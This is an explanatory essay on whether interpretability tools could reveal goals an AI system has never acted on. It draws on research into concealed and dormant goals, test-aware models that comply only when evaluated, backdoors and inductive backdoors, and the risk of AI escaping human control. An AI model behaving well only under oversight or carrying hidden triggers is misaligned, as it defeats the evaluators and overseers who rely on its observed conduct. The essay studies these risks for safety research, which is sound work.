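# Whether interpretability could reveal goals that have never driven behaviour

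## What is being asked, and why can behaviour alone not answer it?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it, rather than only the text or actions it produces. Researchers hope to use it to learn, among other things, what an AI system is aiming at. A goal (or objective) here is an internal state that favours some outcomes over others and can guide the choice of actions. Most goals leave traces in behaviour, so researchers can compare their findings with what the system does. A preference about a kind of action that the system has never been able to take leaves no such trace, and it is not obvious that it leaves one inside the network either.

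Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. The agent looks for suppliers, compares offers and drafts contracts, but a manager must approve each contract before it becomes binding. After two years and several thousand contracts, the agent's record is clean, and the company is considering dropping the approval step. Nobody knows what the agent would sign then, because it has never been able to sign anything on its own.

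The record is good evidence of how the agent drafts contracts but poor evidence of which ones it would sign on its own. Suppose supplier A offers goods at 100, supplier B offers the same goods at 130, and the manager only ever approves the cheaper offer. If the agent knows this, its real choice is between a contract with A and no contract. An agent that wants low prices ranks A first, then B, then no contract. An agent that wants B to prosper ranks B first, but still prefers A to no contract. Both agents therefore always draft the contract with A, but without the manager, the first would sign with A and the second with B.

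There are six strict ways to rank A, B and no contract. The record rules out the three that put no contract above A. Of the three that remain, two lead to a contract with A and one to a contract with B. If there are k offers that the manager would refuse, including B, A comes top in only 2/(k + 2) of the rankings that fit the record. With eight such offers, four in five of those rankings lead to a contract the manager would have refused. The rankings need not be equally likely, because training does not pick goals at random. A developer who rewarded low prices for months has some reason to expect an agent that prefers low prices, but that reason comes from a view about how training shapes goals, not from the approved contracts.

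Asking the agent what it would sign doesn't solve the problem, because its answer is also behaviour, and an agent of either kind could give the reassuring answer.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this point in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Let E be a finite programme of tests, and let θ be a hypothesis about what the system is like, which determines how it would behave in every possible situation. Each θ implies a probability P_θ(D) for every dataset D that the tests could produce. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are equivalent under E if P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for all D. No amount of data from E can then distinguish them, even if they predict very different behaviour elsewhere. The tests can establish only which set of equivalent hypotheses contains the true one.

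Santos-Grueiro's main theorem covers systems that detect some sign that they are being tested and behave accordingly. To show that such systems can exist, he fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which then complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when the prompt only implied one. He trained this difference in deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often it arises by itself. The purchasing agent doesn't need to detect a test. The approval step is an ordinary part of its job, and an agent that has never misled anyone could still sign with B. Santos-Grueiro still sees a use for tests, because they find concrete failures and put bounds on behaviour in the conditions they cover. To narrow the set further, he argues, evaluators need another kind of evidence, such as signals from inside the system.

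### When nobody can afford to run the test

The company could lift the approval rule for orders under 50, watch what the agent signs, and raise the limit if all goes well. This is surely the right approach for stationery, where a mistake costs little. But the company would still have to infer how the agent will handle large contracts from how it handled small ones.

The sixth essay in Joe Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* is about cases where a mistake would be catastrophic. Carlsmith divides an AI's inputs into safe and dangerous ones, where an "input" covers the AI's whole situation, including its history and what it is able to do. On a dangerous input, the AI has a real chance of going rogue and succeeding, for instance by escaping human control or taking power. Developers who rely on an AI's motivations for safety are exposing it to such options and counting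 on it to reject them. The decisive test is to give the AI such an option and see whether it takes it. But that test creates the risk the developers wanted to rule out, and they can't try again after fully losing control. So they have to train and test the AI on safe inputs and infer from those what it will do on dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless, or even always hard. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. An AI also doesn't have to behave well in every conceivable situation, only in the dangerous ones it will actually meet. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith narrows the target further. He argues that the motivation to reject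 rogue options matters most for safety, and that the AI's other motives can be fairly strange as long as that one holds.

On his account, several further difficulties make an AI harder to trust than Bob. Even on safe inputs, the AI's work may be too complicated for people to judge whether it behaved well. If they can judge, they may still fail to train the bad behaviour away. Some situations can't be tested for reasons other than danger. For example, no one can observe how an AI acts in a world where cancer has a cure, because there isn't one. (The purchasing agent is partly an example of this.) The AI may also be working against its testers. If it knows which situations they can safely test and wants to reach one they can't, its good behaviour in the tests is much weaker evidence of how it would act in that situation. Finally, people do not understand how these systems work inside.

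Developers can get closer to the decisive test without running it. One way is to stage a fake rogue option and see whether the AI takes it. Carlsmith thinks this is worth doing but would not count on it, since a sufficiently capable AI may recognise the fake and wait for a real option. Another way is to practise on harmless changes of situation. In his example, developers train an AI never to press a button that gives it more computing power, and want to know whether it will press the button when it first meets a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can hold back fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills from training, check that the AI leaves the button alone with each of them, and then feel fairly safe about Dolphins fans. This seems right, but it relies on Dolphins fans being a lot like Jets fans. The step from having no dangerous options to having some may not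 resemble any change that developers can rehearse. Similarly, the company could check that its agent drafts good contracts for furniture after seeing only stationery, but it would learn rather little about what happens when the manager leaves.

It would be much easier if developers could read an AI's motivations directly instead of guessing them from its behaviour. Carlsmith called this "read access" in rough notes from 2024, which the series has since superseded. In the later essay he writes of "transparency tools" instead, and treats them as partners of behavioural study. (He rates behavioural study highly because researchers can run an AI through a vast range of safe situations at computer speed, which they cannot do with Bob.) Read access would help developers predict behaviour in situations they cannot test, but they would still have to make the prediction. Suppose the company learns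 that its agent values good relations with suppliers. Whether the agent signs with B still depends on whether it believes B is in trouble, what it expects the auditors to notice next month, and how much it minds paying the extra 30. Identifying a goal is also only part of understanding a network's decision-making as defined in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field. The review defines such understanding as being able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical end.

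### Weights, activations and the tools that work on them

A neural network consists mostly of matrices of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. To process an input, the computer turns it into numbers and passes these through one matrix after another, with some simple non-linear steps in between. The intermediate results are called activations. The purchasing agent's weights exist even when nobody is using it. It produces activations for a memo about office chairs when it processes that memo, and these are lost afterwards unless someone has saved them.

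Most interpretability tools work on activations. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read one property from those activations. As a toy example, suppose that one layer of the network produces two numbers per input (real layers produce thousands). Three memos that say a contract needs approval give the activations (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 0), with a mean of (3, 1). Three memos that waive approval give (0, 3), (1, 5) and (2, 4), with a mean of (1, 4). Subtracting the first mean from the second gives the direction (−2, 3), which is the probe. An activation's score is the sum of the products of its numbers and the matching numbers in the probe; up to a scale factor, this projects the activation onto the direction. The "needs approval" memos score −1, 0 and −8, and the "waived" memos score 9, 13 and 8. The group averages are −3 and 10, so their midpoint,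 3.5, can serve as the cut-off. A new memo with the activation (1, 3) scores −2 + 9 = 7, so the probe classes it as a memo that waives approval.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The toy probe ranks all nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. But it also scores unrelated inputs, so a soup recipe with the activation (0, 2) scores 6 and is grouped with the waived approvals. Perhaps the memos that waived approval were shorter, and the probe detects length. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, which need not be the variables the network uses. Labelling is also harder when the property is a goal. The six memos can be labelled by reading them, but labelling activations by whether the agent favours B would normally require looking at what the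 agent did when it could have favoured B, and it has never been in that situation.

Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's behaviour. The researcher adds the direction to the activations during a run and watches the output. In the toy case, adding (−2, 3) to the average "needs approval" activation gives (3, 1) + (−2, 3) = (1, 4), which is the average for "waived". If the direction affects behaviour, the agent should now act as though nobody had to approve the contract. Real directions often fail this test. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents do interpretability research, several agents found directions that separated texts almost perfectly, but very few of those directions steered the model reliably.

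A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable concept is called a feature, and a sparse autoencoder proposes a long list of features without anyone naming the concepts first. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large set, with a penalty for using many at once. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the result as an approximate decomposition, in which each feature's activation is the weight on its direction. If the set contained (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the autoencoder could rebuild an activation of (3, 3) as 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) or as 3 × (1, 1), and the penalty favours the second because it uses fewer directions. People or other language models then look at the texts on which a feature is active and give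 it a label, which may be wrong, as the paper's title suggests. Newer methods, which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) groups under "verbalization", try to translate activations directly into sentences.

Model diffing compares a model with an earlier or reference version of itself to find out what training changed. It can compare outputs, activations on the same texts, or weights. Subtracting the old weights from the new gives exactly the change made by the extra training. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses such differences without access to the training data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified words from secret trigger phrases in small language models without running the suspect models, though he needed a trusted earlier version of each. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through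 Lenses*, compared several kinds of diffing and found that methods based on outputs or activations worked only if the hidden behaviour left some trace on ordinary text. Methods based on weights did not need such a trace, but other tricks defeated them.

Researchers usually test these tools on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to have a hidden goal or behaviour, so that they can check the results against a known answer. An alignment audit is a real investigation, using any mixture of tools and conversation, into whether a model has objectives its developers did not intend.

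When a goal has never been active, the difference between weights and activations matters more than the choice of tool. A model produces activations only for inputs it is run on, and the purchasing agent's two years of saved activations all come from contracts that needed approval. If the agent's liking for B enters its computations only when B is a real possibility, even a perfect probe run over the whole archive would correctly find nothing. The company could write a memo announcing that approval no longer applies and run the agent on it. But only experiments can show whether the agent computes the same things when it reads about signing as when it can sign.

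The weights have no such gap, because they already contain whatever the agent will bring to its first unapproved contract, apart from the instructions and notes that the company has stored for it. This is true whether the preference is already formed or the agent would have to work it out at the time. It also partly answers the complaint that claims about never-expressed goals are unfalsifiable, since there is at least a definite object to examine. But the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and Carlsmith points out that models remain in many respects black boxes even though their developers already have full access to the weights.

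## Can a goal exist in a system that has never acted on it?

Suppose the company drops the approval step, and the purchasing agent signs its first contract with B at 130, although A offered the same goods at 100. We can't tell from the signature alone what was in the network the day before. There are at least four possibilities, and an investigator examining the network before the signing would have had to look for something different in each.

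### Four routes to the same signature

The agent may have had a concealed goal that was already driving its behaviour, even though the behaviour seemed to come from another goal. Perhaps it wanted B to prosper all along, and drafted contracts with A because the manager would have lost trust in it after a string of rejected drafts. It may also have helped B in small ways, for example by writing specifications that B could meet cheaply. The computations behind this goal ran while the agent drafted ordinary contracts, so the saved activations should contain some trace of them.

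A dormant goal has no effect until a particular occasion arises. The agent's weights may make it favour B only when nobody has to approve the contract. The weights would then contain some way of recognising that no approval is needed, and a connection from that recognition to favouring B. Every contract in the archive needed approval, so the saved activations might show neither at work.

Another possibility is that the network contained no preference about signing, only a goal that implies one. Suppose the agent can choose when to pay invoices, and pays early when this keeps a struggling supplier in business. It counts each unit of money spent as −1 and the survival of a supplier as +40. Paying early at a cost of 10 scores 40 − 10 = 30, so it pays early. Now suppose B will close unless it gets this contract, while A is in no danger. Signing with A costs 100 and scores −100. Signing with B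 costs 130 and scores −130 + 40 = −90, so the agent would sign with B. This preference is an untested implication, meaning that it follows from a goal that already guides the system's choices among familiar options, but concerns options the system has never had.

An investigator who searched for a preference about signing would find nothing in this case. She would have to find the goal at work in the invoice decisions, measure how much a supplier's survival counts, and calculate the preference about signing from that. The invoices alone might not be enough. If early payment has never cost more than 10, they show only that survival counts for at least about 10, but B gets the contract only if survival counts for more than 30. A reliable reading of about 40 from inside the network would therefore let her predict that B gets the contract, which she could not do from the invoices alone.

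Finally, the agent's preference may have been unformed, meaning that the agent worked it out only when the option appeared. In that case, it read the memo saying it could now sign, considered what a company that trusted it would want, found a friendly message from B in its notes, and settled on B. If the memo had been worded differently, it might have settled on A. Before that day, the network contained only the procedure that would produce the preference and the facts and habits that procedure would use. At best, the investigator could learn which answers the procedure gives to various memos and how much those answers vary.

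Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) separates occurrent desires, which are playing some role in a person's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. For example, Ben wants new skates for months, but for most of that time the desire plays no role in his thinking. A dormant goal resembles a standing desire that has never become occurrent. In Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker give an example of a desire that arises without a prior standing desire. Someone who has disliked every perfume he ever tried smells one on a colleague and suddenly wants to buy it. An examination of his mind the day before would have found the aversion but not the desire for this perfume, which did not yet exist.

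### Goals in conduct and goals inside

Some philosophers would say that a goal nobody has ever acted on is hardly a goal. Lauria and Deonna call the view that desires are essentially motivations to act the main dogma about desire, and complain that philosophers since Hume have mostly assumed it without defending it in detail. Behavioural accounts of goals in AI are similar, in that they treat a goal as whatever best explains and predicts a system's conduct. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts these with mechanistic accounts, which treat a goal as a distinct internal state that researchers could find by probing, and objects to both.

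Their main behavioural example is a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues. A decision is goal-directed towards a utility function (a scoring of outcomes) to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it maximises that function. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze scores high for the goal of reaching cheese, and a mouse that wanders at random scores low. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system can never be goal-directed towards a utility function it cannot affect.

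While the manager refuses every contract with B, this measure gives every purchasing agent a score of zero for the goal that B gets the contract, because no draft can change that outcome. Even an agent that would sign with B tomorrow scores zero. When the approval step is removed, that agent's score jumps. Either the agent gained a goal without any change to its weights, or the measure had missed a goal it already had. Rajcic and Søgaard would not choose between these descriptions, because they think such a measure only shows how well a formal model fits a system. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that crediting something with beliefs and aims is a useful way of predicting it. On this view, several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, and for two years "wants low prices" and "wants B to prosper" both predicted every draft the agent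 wrote.

A defender of the behavioural account can reply that it should cover possible as well as actual conduct. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which concludes that AI agents built on language models can have desires under almost every theory it considers, quotes Robert Stalnaker's well-known formulation that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. An agent can have a disposition it has never exercised, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. This is surely the better version of the account, and it allows for dormant goals.

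But a disposition is a disposition to act under certain conditions, so an account of dispositions must specify which conditions count. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, argues that if any condition counted, we would have to credit Gandhi with a murderous disposition. He would have attempted murder if he had come to believe that murder was desirable and that the occasion had arrived, but it would be absurd to call him murderously disposed for that reason. Milligan therefore rules out conditions that include a change in what the person finds desirable or in their beliefs about which acts would bring about the desired outcome. In his view, a person who would see what to do only when the situation arose merely has a disposition to form a disposition.

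The restriction on what the agent finds desirable seems right for the purchasing agent too. If it would sign with B only after a persuasive memo had changed its ranking of outcomes, it does not favour B now. But the restriction on beliefs about means goes too far. Dropping the approval step changes those beliefs, since signing with B becomes a way of helping B, but an agent that already ranked B's prosperity first keeps that ranking and only gains a way to act on it. Milligan notes that some philosophers regard the difference between having a disposition and being disposed to form one as a quibble, and cites Michael Smith. The difference may not matter for predicting the first signature, if the disposition to form the preference is reliable enough, but it matters a good deal for deciding what an investigator could find beforehand.

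Milligan proposes his restrictions to support a stronger claim, which Galen Strawson made before him, that desire needs no disposition to act at all. Strawson's book *Mental Reality* (1994) describes the "weather watchers", intelligent creatures who live rooted to the ground and care deeply about the local weather. They have beliefs, emotions and desires but are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior", according to the passage quoted in *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a post on the philosophy blog Atheist Ethicist. They are not even disposed to behave. If such creatures are conceivable, and one of them can want the sun to come out, then wanting something is not the same as being disposed to act.

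Döring and Eker reply that the weather watchers have no desires. According to the blog Atheist Ethicist, they hold that a person desires an outcome only if she has at least one kind of action open to her that she does not regard as useless for bringing it about. The purchasing agent might fail this condition. If it believes that nothing it could do would get B a contract, then on this view it does not desire that B get one until the rule changes. The blog's author finds it implausible that desires switch on and off in this way. He is discussing their related claim that nobody desires what she already believes to be the case, but his comparison also applies here. If a compass breaks and someone replaces it a few minutes later, nobody supposes that the magnetic field disappeared in between.

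The same author concedes that a force always cancelled by an equal and opposite force might exist, but nobody would have a reason to postulate it. Likewise, he says, nobody would have a reason to credit the weather watchers with desires. This is true as long as conduct is the only evidence, but it leaves open whether the desires exist. The objection would be much weaker if someone could examine the watchers' insides and find what underlies desires in creatures that do act.

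Strawson's own account of the watchers' desires is less help with AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he ties desire to pleasure and displeasure and holds that it requires consciousness, so a network without feelings would have no desires. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, accepts the argument against defining desire as a disposition to act, but extends it to feelings. If we can imagine the watchers without the capacity to act, we can also imagine them without the capacity to enjoy sunshine. These "Disaffected Weather Watchers" would still set standards for the weather and note whether it met them. Roughley takes the core of wanting to be an attitude that could be expressed as "Let it be the case that p", for any state of affairs p. He admits that this may not be what people ordinarily call wanting. He also thinks that a creature needs beliefs to have this attitude, because it must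 have some conception of how things are. For a network, this suggests looking for a representation of how things are, a standard, and some comparison between them.

The weather watchers are a more extreme case than the company's, because their preferences could never affect any action under any conditions. The company is worried only about a state that has produced no action so far but would produce one if the approval step were removed. A dispositional account can accept that such a state exists, so the harder dispute is about whether the state is a distinct thing inside the network.

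### Is there a distinct state to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard's first objection to this idea is a problem of granularity, which they think affects behavioural accounts as well. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only an end to its hunger. Formally, a goal described by n conditions is hard to tell from one with an extra condition added. For the purchasing agent, that extra condition is what an investigator needs to detect. "Buy cheaply" and "buy cheaply when a manager is checking" coincide on every contract in the archive, so an investigator who finds something inside the network that matches "buy cheaply" on those contracts still doesn't know which of the two it is.

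Another objection is that different internals can implement the same goal, so what a probe learns from one system may not apply to another. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow may still be looking for cheese, because the yellow things in its maze are cheese. They cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found that mouse brains tracked progress through the structure of a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal this way without representing it explicitly.

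Rajcic and Søgaard also ran a small experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Linear and non-linear classifiers both performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the type of classifier may explain this result, but think the deeper reason is that networks do not encode goals directly.

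A toy case suggests a less drastic reading. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and the result by b, so that it computes abx. The pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give 6x, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both give −6x. No linear probe on a and b can separate the two groups, because the average of each group is (0, 0), but multiplying a by b separates them. Similarly, one could normally tell the 1,000 networks apart by running them on points from both tasks and seeing which points they sort correctly. The weights therefore determine the task, but a classifier that was given no information about how the weights work together failed to extract it. This is a reason to distrust naive searches of raw weights, but only weak evidence that the weights contain nothing to find. Networks trained to sort points are also a limited model of an agent with goals.

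A modest form of the internal-state account survives these objections. An investigator studying one agent needs to know only how that agent works, and she can use its behaviour on familiar contracts to interpret what she finds. Both accounts can accept that if the agent would sign with B on the first free day, however the company worded the memo, then whatever makes this true is already in its weights or stored notes. But whatever produces this disposition may be spread across parts that do many other jobs, with no single direction that represents favouring B.

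Not every such disposition is a goal, either. Döring and Eker discuss Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees. They argue that he may have only a compulsive urge. A desire also disposes a person to form long-term intentions, fit them into wider plans and adopt general policies, whereas an urge does not. An agent that writes B's name whenever the approval line is missing from a form may likewise have only an urge. If it had the goal of helping B, it would also tend to choose among different means, and to hold off signing if signing would hurt B. An investigator should expect a goal to be connected with planning in ways that a reflex need not be.

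### How could an unused goal get there?

A network does not acquire complicated machinery for no reason. Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For each weight w, the training program calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss L would change if w changed slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight can change the loss only by changing the output y, so by the chain rule

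∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂y) × (∂y/∂w).

If changing a weight w does not affect the output y on any training input, ∂y/∂w is zero on all of them, and so is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. Training on that loss therefore gives w no updates.

Suppose a tiny network gives each supplier a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. x₁ is 1 if the contract needs approval, x₂ is 1 if the supplier is a long-standing one, and x₃ is 1 if the company has waived approval; otherwise each is 0. The weights start at (0, 0, 0.3), where the 0.3 is an accident of random initialisation. The only training example is a long-standing supplier whose contract needs approval, (1, 1, 0), with a desired score of 2. The network's initial score is 0. With squared error as the loss, the gradient is 2 × (0 − 2) × (1, 1, 0) = (−4, −4, 0). A step of size 0.25 against the gradient changes the weights to (1, 1, 0.3) and the score to 2. The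 third weight is still 0.3, and repeating this example will never change it.

Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the weight is in use. This can slowly erase an unused part of a model but can't create one. For example, if each step multiplies the third weight by 0.9999, the weight falls from 0.3 to about 0.11 after 10,000 steps and to about 0.00001 after 100,000.

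A working preference for B would need much more than a stray 0.3. The network would have to recognise the occasion, represent B, and let the occasion affect what it does about B, and random starting values are very unlikely to produce all of that. But if such a preference already exists and has no effect on outputs, the loss does not push further training on approved contracts to remove it, however good the agent's record becomes, though weight decay may slowly erode it. A concealed goal does affect outputs, so training can strengthen or weaken it. In a real network, a dormant preference seldom has no effect at all, because most parts share weights with others. Training unrelated to B may therefore shift the signals that would have triggered the preference, or change what the preference does.

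The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a variant of the action theory of desire, from Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, on which a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions, whether or not it actually disposes anyone to perform them. This could allow for a goal that has never been used, but only if the parts that make it up have functions. If parts of a network get their functions from what training selected them for, as organs get theirs from evolution, then a part that the loss never touched has no function. An unused goal would then have to be made of parts that the loss did affect.

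One such history is reuse. The weight of 40 that the agent gives to a supplier's survival exists because it affected decisions about invoices, and the same machinery would apply to the first free contract. Reuse is a natural origin for an untested implication, and it should leave the trace that is easiest to verify. The relevant directions should be active on everyday inputs, and steering along them should change everyday decisions, so an investigator can check her reading against observed behaviour before extending it to contract signatures. Whether the agent would carry the goal over to a new kind of option is a guess until someone tests it.

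The preference may also come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. That text includes corrupt buyers, loyal friends and employees who wait until the boss has left. To predict what such characters will sign, a model needs some representation of what they want. This representation did receive a gradient, because it affected predictions, even though the goal has never driven the agent's own actions. In that case the trace should already exist in the pretrained model and be active on stories about such people. Comparing the agent with its pretrained version might show nothing new in the preference itself, and at most a change in what connects it to the agent's own role. A positive finding would be hard to interpret, because any model that can write a convincing corrupt buyer must represent that buyer's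 preferences somehow, and nearly all such models might still sign honestly.

The preference could also be a by-product of training for something else. In the toy network, the input (0, 1, 1) represents a long-standing supplier when the company has waived approval. Its score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 during training, although no training example involved waived approval. The increase comes entirely from the second weight, which training raised for use on approved contracts. A by-product of this kind should leave a difference between the weights before and after the training that caused it, but the difference may consist of small changes across many weights, and it need not match any concept an investigator would think to look for. Experiments are needed to find out how readable such differences are in practice.

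### Tendencies that were not in the training data

By-products can be far larger and stranger than the toy network suggests. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, which means they trained the finished model further, using 208 examples that it went through three times. Each example asked for a species of bird and gave a 19th-century name that people no longer use. Afterwards the model behaved in many unrelated contexts as if it were living in the 19th century. When asked how many states the US has, it answered 38, and it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

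Betley and colleagues offer an explanation, though they stress that explaining a result afterwards is easier than predicting it. Compare three hypotheses about what the model is imitating: a modern assistant, a 19th-century speaker, and a speaker who is modern except on the subject of birds. A modern assistant would almost never give 208 old names in a row, so the data count heavily against it. The other two predict the data equally well. What separates them is how probable each was beforehand, by Bayes' rule:

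P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis).

If the 19th-century speaker had a prior probability of one in ten thousand and the bird eccentric one in ten million (both numbers are invented), the 19th-century speaker would still be a thousand times more probable after any number of bird names. Betley and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies something like these priors, since the pretraining data includes a great deal by 19th-century writers and nothing by people who turn Victorian only when asked about birds. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which makes relatively restricted changes to a model, and they think the representations available to the model probably changed very little. If that is right, pretraining supplied the 19th-century speaker and fine-tuning on the bird names made the assistant adopt it, so inheritance and by-product would both be part of the explanation.

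In another experiment they found a trace of this inside the network. They trained a model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. When they compared sparse-autoencoder features before and after training, the features that had become more active concerned Israel in general rather than Israeli food, so the internal change matched the broad tendency better than it matched the training data. This is encouraging for finding a by-product by looking inside a model, although here the researchers could also see the tendency by asking political questions.

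Betley and colleagues' conditional experiments come closer to a dormant goal. They trained a model only on examples of benevolent goals, and it kept to those goals until the prompt contained a particular cue, when it adopted malevolent ones. Neither the cue nor the malevolent behaviour was in the fine-tuning data, so a developer who read every example would have seen only benevolent goals. The model had connected the cue to the behaviour through knowledge acquired before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor. In an ordinary backdoor, the training data contains both the trigger and the hidden response.

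In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on a series of cues, each with its own behaviour, and tested it on cues from the series that they had left out of training. The training runs differed only in their random seeds, but only some produced the right behaviour for the missing cues. In those runs, accuracy on the missing cues jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no corresponding jump in the training loss. This roughly fits the gradient argument, because the loss measures performance only on the training examples and need not reflect a change in how the model would behave on other inputs.

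These results show that fine-tuning can create tendencies that never appeared in the training data, including some that appear only in response to a cue. They are weaker evidence about goals. Behaving as if the year were 1880 is a persona rather than an aim, and even the malevolent behaviour may be closer to playing a part than to pursuing an outcome across varied circumstances. All the tendencies were also easy to elicit, since the researchers only had to type the right question or cue. Nobody can safely run the same kind of test with a large contract, and nobody would know which cue to type for a preference that no one suspects. Betley and colleagues have no general theory of which broad tendencies a narrow dataset will produce, and they leave to future work whether existing methods for detecting backdoors would find inductive backdoors.

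## Does a model represent actions it does not take or does not have?

In its two years, the purchasing agent has never drafted a contract with the most expensive supplier on its list, although it always could have. If it considered drafting one and decided against it, the network computed something about that action. The agent has also never signed a contract, because it has never been able to. The network still has a concept of signing, since its training text contains many signatures and its instructions leave approval to the manager. Finally, the agent has never bought anything through a kind of market that will not be invented until 2031. The network has no concept of that market, so any preference about it would have to follow from the agent's present goals or form later.

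An investigator can therefore hope to find only options the agent rejected and unavailable actions it knows about. The evidence is much better for rejected options.

### Routes that a Sokoban agent drops

Much of this evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, in which a training program strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent was "model-free", meaning it was given no simulator for trying out moves in advance, and they wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway.

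The network is unusually easy to examine. The board has 8 × 8 squares, and each of the network's three main layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move. The researchers guessed that the agent would plan with two concepts, agent movement and box movement. Agent movement is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, or "never" if it won't step there again. Box movement is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again. Both depend on later moves, so the researchers could label the squares only after watching the rest of the game.

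They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the activations. The smallest probe used only the 32 numbers for one square and had 160 parameters, 32 for each of the five labels, so it could do little planning itself. It still did far better than a similar probe given the raw board. Applying it to all 64 squares produced a map of arrows, which usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets before the agent had followed them. The arrows became more accurate if the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation.

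Some of the arrows showed routes that the agent never took. In one level, they first showed a short route for pushing a box down a corridor to a nearby target. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. Within the first two steps of the game, arrows showing a longer route for the same box replaced them. In other levels, the arrows first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. Somebody who only watched the game would not know that the network had computed the discarded routes.

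The researchers also built levels where the obvious first push is a mistake. It moves a box onto a target at the mouth of a corridor, which seals another box and target inside. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps of standing still to do as well when it was 14 squares long. In the published examples, the arrows for this push appear at the start and change once a route growing backwards from the far end reaches the mouth of the corridor.

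The arrows might still play no part in choosing moves, so Bush and colleagues tested whether steering the agent's activations would change its route. In 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares along the short path, and its direction for an arrow to those at the start of the long path. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer. Similar changes to box routes worked in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases. Directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size, worked in about 30% of cases for agent paths and 4% to 32% for box routes.

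So this network can represent a course of action that it later rejects, using the same internal representation that guides the moves it makes. The evidence about rejected routes is weaker than the percentages, because it consists of selected examples in levels that the researchers designed. The probe also shows only which route the network currently favours, not how much worse it rated the others.

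Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a network of the same design and found how it drops a route. Some of its channels, each holding one number per square, directly represent moves such as "push the box right from here". In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first. Connections between the channels then let the slightly stronger route suppress the other within a step or two. When the researchers cut those connections, both routes stayed active. A rejected option may therefore be readable only briefly, and activations saved at the final decision might contain only the chosen one.

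### Moves that were not possible

The rejected routes were available to the Sokoban agent in the sense that matters for the purchasing agent. They consisted of ordinary pushes, and the Sokoban agent had trained on 250 million moves.

Bush and colleagues came a little closer to answering this question by showing the agent levels that had boxes and targets but no player, so no move could change anything. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets, which shows that a network can compute a plan it cannot carry out. In some levels it later lost the routes, and the researchers could not explain why.

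They also removed walls in the middle of a game, which opened better routes. In three of their five published examples the agent switched to the new route, and in the other two it kept to the old one. They conjecture that the network treats some plans as complete and stops searching. Nothing in these examples suggests that the network had stored a preference about the new route before the wall disappeared. It had a procedure for finding routes, which did not always respond to the change.

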